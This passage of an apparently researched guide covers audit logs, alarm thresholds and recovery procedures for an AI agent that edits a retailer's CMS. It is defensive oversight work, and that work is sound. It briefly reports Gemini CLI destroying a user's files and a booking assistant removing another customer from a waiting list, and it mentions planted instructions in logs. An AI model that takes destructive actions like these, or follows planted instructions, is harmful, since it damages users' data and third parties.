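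*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete records. It also recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released this joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). A centre at NIST, the US standards institute, has also called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

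Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change a record unnoticed. The second is an append-only log, which accepts new records but no deletions. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each record also includes a short code calculated from the previous record, so changing an old record breaks the chain. The highest level adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log. Someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate an unsigned chain, so the retailer should at least keep append-only copies in a storage account that neither the agent nor the gateway can delete from.

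Checking and signing every tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that does both, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

The gateway should log each call before sending it, as it does for queries, and add the result afterwards. If it can't write to the log, it should refuse the call. Amir's WordPress plugin, Agent Abilities for MCP, also logs each call before running it.

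### Shared accounts

If the agent signs in as Keller, the CMS records Keller as the author of both the agent's edits and Keller's own, and nobody can reliably separate them later. This is easy to do by accident, because the simplest way to connect an agent to Amir's plugin makes it act as the person who approves the connection. Some logs partly solve this. DatoCMS's *Audit log event* describes records that distinguish a person from an access token, and Contentful can include enough characters of the credential in its logs to tell one credential from another.

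A dedicated account, by contrast, hides which editor made the request. The gateway should therefore take the editor's name from the login of whoever started the task, not from the agent. Contentstack, another CMS maker, runs every agent call under the user's own sign-in and keeps a separate list showing each call's tool, status, timing and any error. If an agent starts helper agents, each record also needs the number of the parent task, as in the sample format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

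### Secrets and personal data in the log

A log that contains working credentials is a target for thieves. Contentful's *Near real-time audit logs* describes a sensible compromise, in which the company blanks out the middle of each credential and keeps only a short piece at each end.

Amir's plugin goes further and stores the names of a call's arguments but never their values. This protects customers' data, but after the washing mistake the log would show that the agent had changed a description without showing what it wrote. The retailer should store the values for product text and blank out anything that could identify a shopper, such as the name on a review. The old and new texts could be kept separately, with tighter access, and the log could refer to them.

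The log also contains personal data about staff. Jetpack, Automattic's add-on for WordPress sites, records users' email addresses, roles and login names, and for some events their IP addresses. It keeps this data indefinitely in long-term storage, even after the site's owner can no longer see the events. The retailer should tell its editors what the log records and delete the data after a set period, perhaps a year.

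The log contains text that the agent read or wrote, so it can include planted instructions. If another agent searches the log after an incident, that agent shouldn't have any tool that can change the website.

### What content management systems record by default

No log in this comparison covers all the fields the retailer needs.

| Field | Contentful's near real-time log | Jetpack's Activity Log | Agent Abilities for MCP |
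|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person behind a dedicated agent account | No | No | No |
| Task number | No | No | No |
| Action | The request and its address | The type of activity | The tool |
| Text before and after | No | No | No |
| Refused calls | Yes | Failed logins | Yes |
| Keyword queries spent | No | No | No |

Contentful has two logs. Its *Set up Audit Logs* describes a daily export that is available on specific plans and leaves out read requests. The newer log requires an Enterprise plan and includes reads. Contentful aims to deliver each event in the newer log within five minutes but doesn't guarantee delivery, and it discards undelivered events if the customer's storage fails for 24 hours, so an action may have happened even if the log doesn't show it. The newer log also includes the name that the calling program supplies, so a program written by the retailer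 could put the task number in that name.

On Jetpack's free plan, owners see only the latest 20 events, a limit the retailer's agent would reach in 80 minutes. The Pro plan shows 30 days of history but no more than 1,000 events at a time, about eight days of the agent's changes. Owners can't export the log, and an administrator of a self-hosted site can switch it off. Jetpack also records the deletion of categories and tags, which WordPress can't restore, but doesn't show those events to the owner.

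Other products have gaps in their logging that would matter most after a serious fault. Sitecore's *Audit log retention policy* warns that the company may remove high-volume events to keep its system stable, and a runaway agent would produce such events. Strapi's *Audit Logs* lists publishing, deletions, discarded drafts and restored versions among the recorded events, but a configuration setting can disable the feature. An administrator can clear the log in Amir's plugin. Sending copies of the log elsewhere reduces these risks, and the WordPress plugin *Simple History* can send them to several outside services.

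### Alarms based on a normal day

The agent normally saves 120 drafts and runs 600 queries a day. Over eight hours, that averages 15 drafts and 75 queries an hour, though they come in bursts.

| Event | Normal level | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries changed in an hour | 15 | 40 | Pause the agent |
| Entries changed in one task | 8 | 25 | Pause the task |
| Edit to an entry outside the task's list | 0 | 1 | Pause the task |
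| The same query within one task | Once | Third time | End the task |
| Queries in an hour | 75 | 200 | Alert the editor and the subscription's owner |
| Refused call to publish, delete or change permissions | 0 | 1 | Alert, and pause the agent at five |
| CMS edit by the agent's account that isn't in the gateway's log | 0 | 1 | Revoke the credential |

These thresholds leave room for a product with 20 variants. The retailer should compare them with its busiest legitimate hour in the first two weeks.

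For the third alarm, the gateway needs a list of the entries that belong to the task. It can build this list by looking up the product's variants when an editor starts the task. If the agent finds more pages that need changing, it should ask the editor to add them.

The last alarm detects a stolen credential. If the CMS shows an edit by the agent's account and the gateway has no record of it, something else used the credential. On Contentful, an edit that appears only in the gateway's record isn't reliable evidence of a problem, because Contentful's log can miss events.

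Contentful's event format can also make a simple alarm inaccurate. The log usually records publishing as an "update", so the alarm has to check the request's address to detect it. Publishing 60 entries in bulk produces a single event that lists the entries in a separate part, so an alarm that counts events would register one change.

The gateway should apply the pauses itself instead of waiting for the CMS log. An agent making ten edits a second could make 3,000, one for every page on the site, during the five-minute wait for Contentful's log.

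### The recovery procedure

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** If the agent is still working, it can overwrite pages as fast as people restore them. Removing a plugin may not be enough. Uninstalling Amir's plugin deletes its activity log but doesn't by itself end the agent's access.
2. **Stop running tasks and scheduled releases.** The retailer should also pause newsletters, the product feed and any automation that publishes entries. If a live text could hurt someone, an editor should take the page offline now and repair it later.
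3. **List the affected entries.** Someone copies the log to a safe place, then searches it by task number, agent account and time. For each entry, the list needs the version before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current one.
4. **Restore the old versions.** An ordinary script should do this from an administrator's account, and set aside every entry that a colleague has edited since.
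5. **Check references.** The retailer should run its nightly link and image check at once, because a restored page may refer to a deleted size chart or file.
6. **Reconcile the queries.** Suppose the gateway has settled 592 queries for the day and marked three as unknown, while the supplier's meter shows 640. Even if the supplier counted all three, 45 queries came from somewhere else.

Those 45 could come from a colleague's script or from a route that nobody had listed. For example, AtlasMCP, a plugin described in *MCP Server for WordPress*, lets an agent request keyword figures from Semrush, a search-data company, with a key saved on the website. Each report uses the owner's Semrush units, and the request would never pass through the retailer's gateway.

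The agent shouldn't repair its own damage. After Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files in a failed move, the user asked it to reverse the move. Vanlightly describes how it then searched for the files in a folder that had never existed. An agent with limited permissions may also be unable to repair what it has done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list, but could not put the customer back.

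### Version history, trash, journals and backups

| Method | What it restores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Earlier text of an existing entry | Deleted entries, and often settings and files |
| Trash | Deleted items, for a limited time | Anything the CMS deletes permanently |
| Before-state journal | Whatever the journal saved before each change | Changes made by another route |
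| Separate backup | The site at one moment | Everything that has happened since |

**Version history** varies in what it saves and may leave out parts of a post. WordPress saves the title, the main text and the excerpt. PublishPress' *What Post Details Are Stored in WordPress Revisions?* says that owners have to restore the web address, categories, tags, featured image and custom fields by hand. A shop that keeps its washing instructions in a custom field would therefore have no old version of them.

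Contentful saves a version only when someone publishes an entry. Editors can easily restore a page's last published text, but if the agent overwrites a colleague's unpublished work, there is no version to restore. Contentstack's *Entry versioning, comparison, and rollback* describes a safer design in which every save creates a complete version that nobody can overwrite. On systems like Contentful, the gateway should save a copy of the entry, including unpublished changes, before each of the agent's edits.

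Restoring an earlier version doesn't always change the live page. According to Strapi's *Content History*, the old version comes back as a draft, so visitors keep seeing the incorrect page until somebody publishes the draft. Kentico's *Content versioning* describes the same behaviour and warns that a restore erases any unpublished changes.

Deleted pages can be restored from the trash only for a limited time (30 days on WordPress.com), so someone should review the agent's deletions every week. Menus might bypass the trash. WordPress VIP's *WordPress MCP tools* lists tools that permanently delete a menu with all its items.

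**A before-state journal** stores the old content before each change, so it can cover settings that version history leaves out. AtlasMCP keeps one for seven days, or a year in the paid version, and can undo a bulk job as a whole. A mistake that takes five working days to notice is a week old by then, so the seven-day journal may already have deleted the old content. The retailer's own log can serve as a journal for as long as the retailer keeps the old texts.

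**Backups** are the last resort, since a full restore would also delete recent orders. The retailer should load the backup into a separate copy of the site and take only the lost entries from it. It should also make sure that no credential the agent could find gives access to the backups, as one did at PocketOS.

None of these methods corrects copies outside the CMS or restores spent queries. After the washing mistake, the retailer also has to send newsletter readers a correction, publish a new product feed and refund any customer who has ruined a jacket.

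### When a colleague has edited the page since

In three days, editors may have changed several of the 50 pages for other reasons, and a script that restores all 50 would erase their work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, used text files to compare three ways of undoing an agent's edit after someone else had changed the file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Three-way merge |
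|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone changed another paragraph | Their work is lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, their work kept |
| Someone changed the same line | Their work is lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

A three-way merge compares the text before the agent's edit, the agent's version and the current version, which shows who changed what. Each result was the same in all four test files. The researchers wrote these small files for the experiment, and nobody edited them during the restore, so the results show how the methods differ but not how often a merge would succeed on real pages.

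A CMS makes merging easier because it stores an entry in separate fields. If the agent changed the description and a colleague changed the price, the script can restore only the description. On Contentful, the script can safely restore a page automatically if its version number hasn't risen since an editor published the agent's text. If the number has risen, someone has changed the page again, and the script should compare the fields. If the description has changed, a person has to decide whether to restore it, because the colleague may already have corrected the temperature.

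The colleague might also save the page between the script's check and its restore. Editors should therefore avoid changing the affected pages while the script runs, unless the CMS rejects updates based on an outdated version.

### Research on undoing agents' actions

Few agent systems can undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 cover different kinds of rollback, such as correcting a stored fact and reversing a payment, and reversing effects outside the agent was rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains why. A program can always cut an agent's memory back to an earlier point, but whether it can undo a change in the world depends on the action.

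One approach, borrowed from databases, pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If a task fails after the agent has edited five pages, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order, starting with the fifth. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples: SagaLLM, which prepares the compensating steps when it plans the work, and STRATUS, which has an undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions. Both depend on the service offering a suitable compensating step. For this reason, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding of its six controls to support.

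*AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's memory and its working environment to an earlier point, and keeps notes from the failed attempt so the agent can try again. This suits a test environment. On the retailer's live site, returning everything to 10 a.m. would also undo colleagues' work since then.

Waghmare and Sufi provide the most useful test of whether a particular action can be reversed exactly. They argue that three conditions must hold: somebody saved the complete earlier state, the person undoing the action already has the right to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A draft can meet all three, but a published page fails the third even if the CMS has kept every version.

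Their experiments also show that a successful undo can destroy data. In a small database, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also deleted the user's row. A check that only compares the site with its state before the incident would have counted this as a success, so a restore test also has to confirm that later work survived.

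Reversibility labels for individual tools are less reliable. Waghmare and Sufi rated how reversible 536 MCP tools are, with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample, agreeing with only 75 of 148 ratings and judging 67 of the actions harder to reverse than first rated. Many differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could repair it, which vary between companies. The retailer should test the undo on its own site instead of relying on a label.

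### A rehearsal with 50 entries

The joint guidance from the six agencies recommends testing the response to a compromised agent in advance. For the retailer, a realistic test is to restore 50 pages and time how long it takes.

A colleague copies 50 product pages in the live environment and keeps the copies out of the menus, the site's search and the product feed. An older help page from Contentful says version history works only in the main environment, so a test environment might give a misleading result. The colleague publishes the copies, has the agent put a wrong washing temperature on all of them, and publishes 30 of the changed pages. An editor then changes the price on five pages and rewrites the description on three. Finally, the colleague deletes a spare size chart that ten of the pages use, and runs three keyword queries outside the gateway.

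The person doing the restore knows only that a customer has complained about one jacket.

| Step | Target time from the complaint |
|---|---|
| Credential revoked, and a test call with it fails | 5 minutes |
| Tasks, releases, newsletters and feed stopped | 10 minutes |
| Complete list of the 50 entries | 25 minutes |
| Untouched pages restored and live pages republished | 45 minutes |
| Pages with later edits resolved, references checked | 75 minutes |
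| Queries reconciled | The supplier's next meter update |

Restoring all 50 pages by hand would take two and a half hours, at three minutes a page. That is too slow if shopping sites fetch the product feed every two hours, unless someone has stopped the feed first.

The rehearsal succeeds if 42 pages have their old text back, five have the old description with the editor's new price, and a person has decided what to do with the other three. No page outside the 50 should have changed. The restorer should also have found the missing size chart and the three extra queries without a hint. If the list of affected pages is incomplete, the retailer should fix the log before the agent works again, because a faster script won't restore pages missing from the list.
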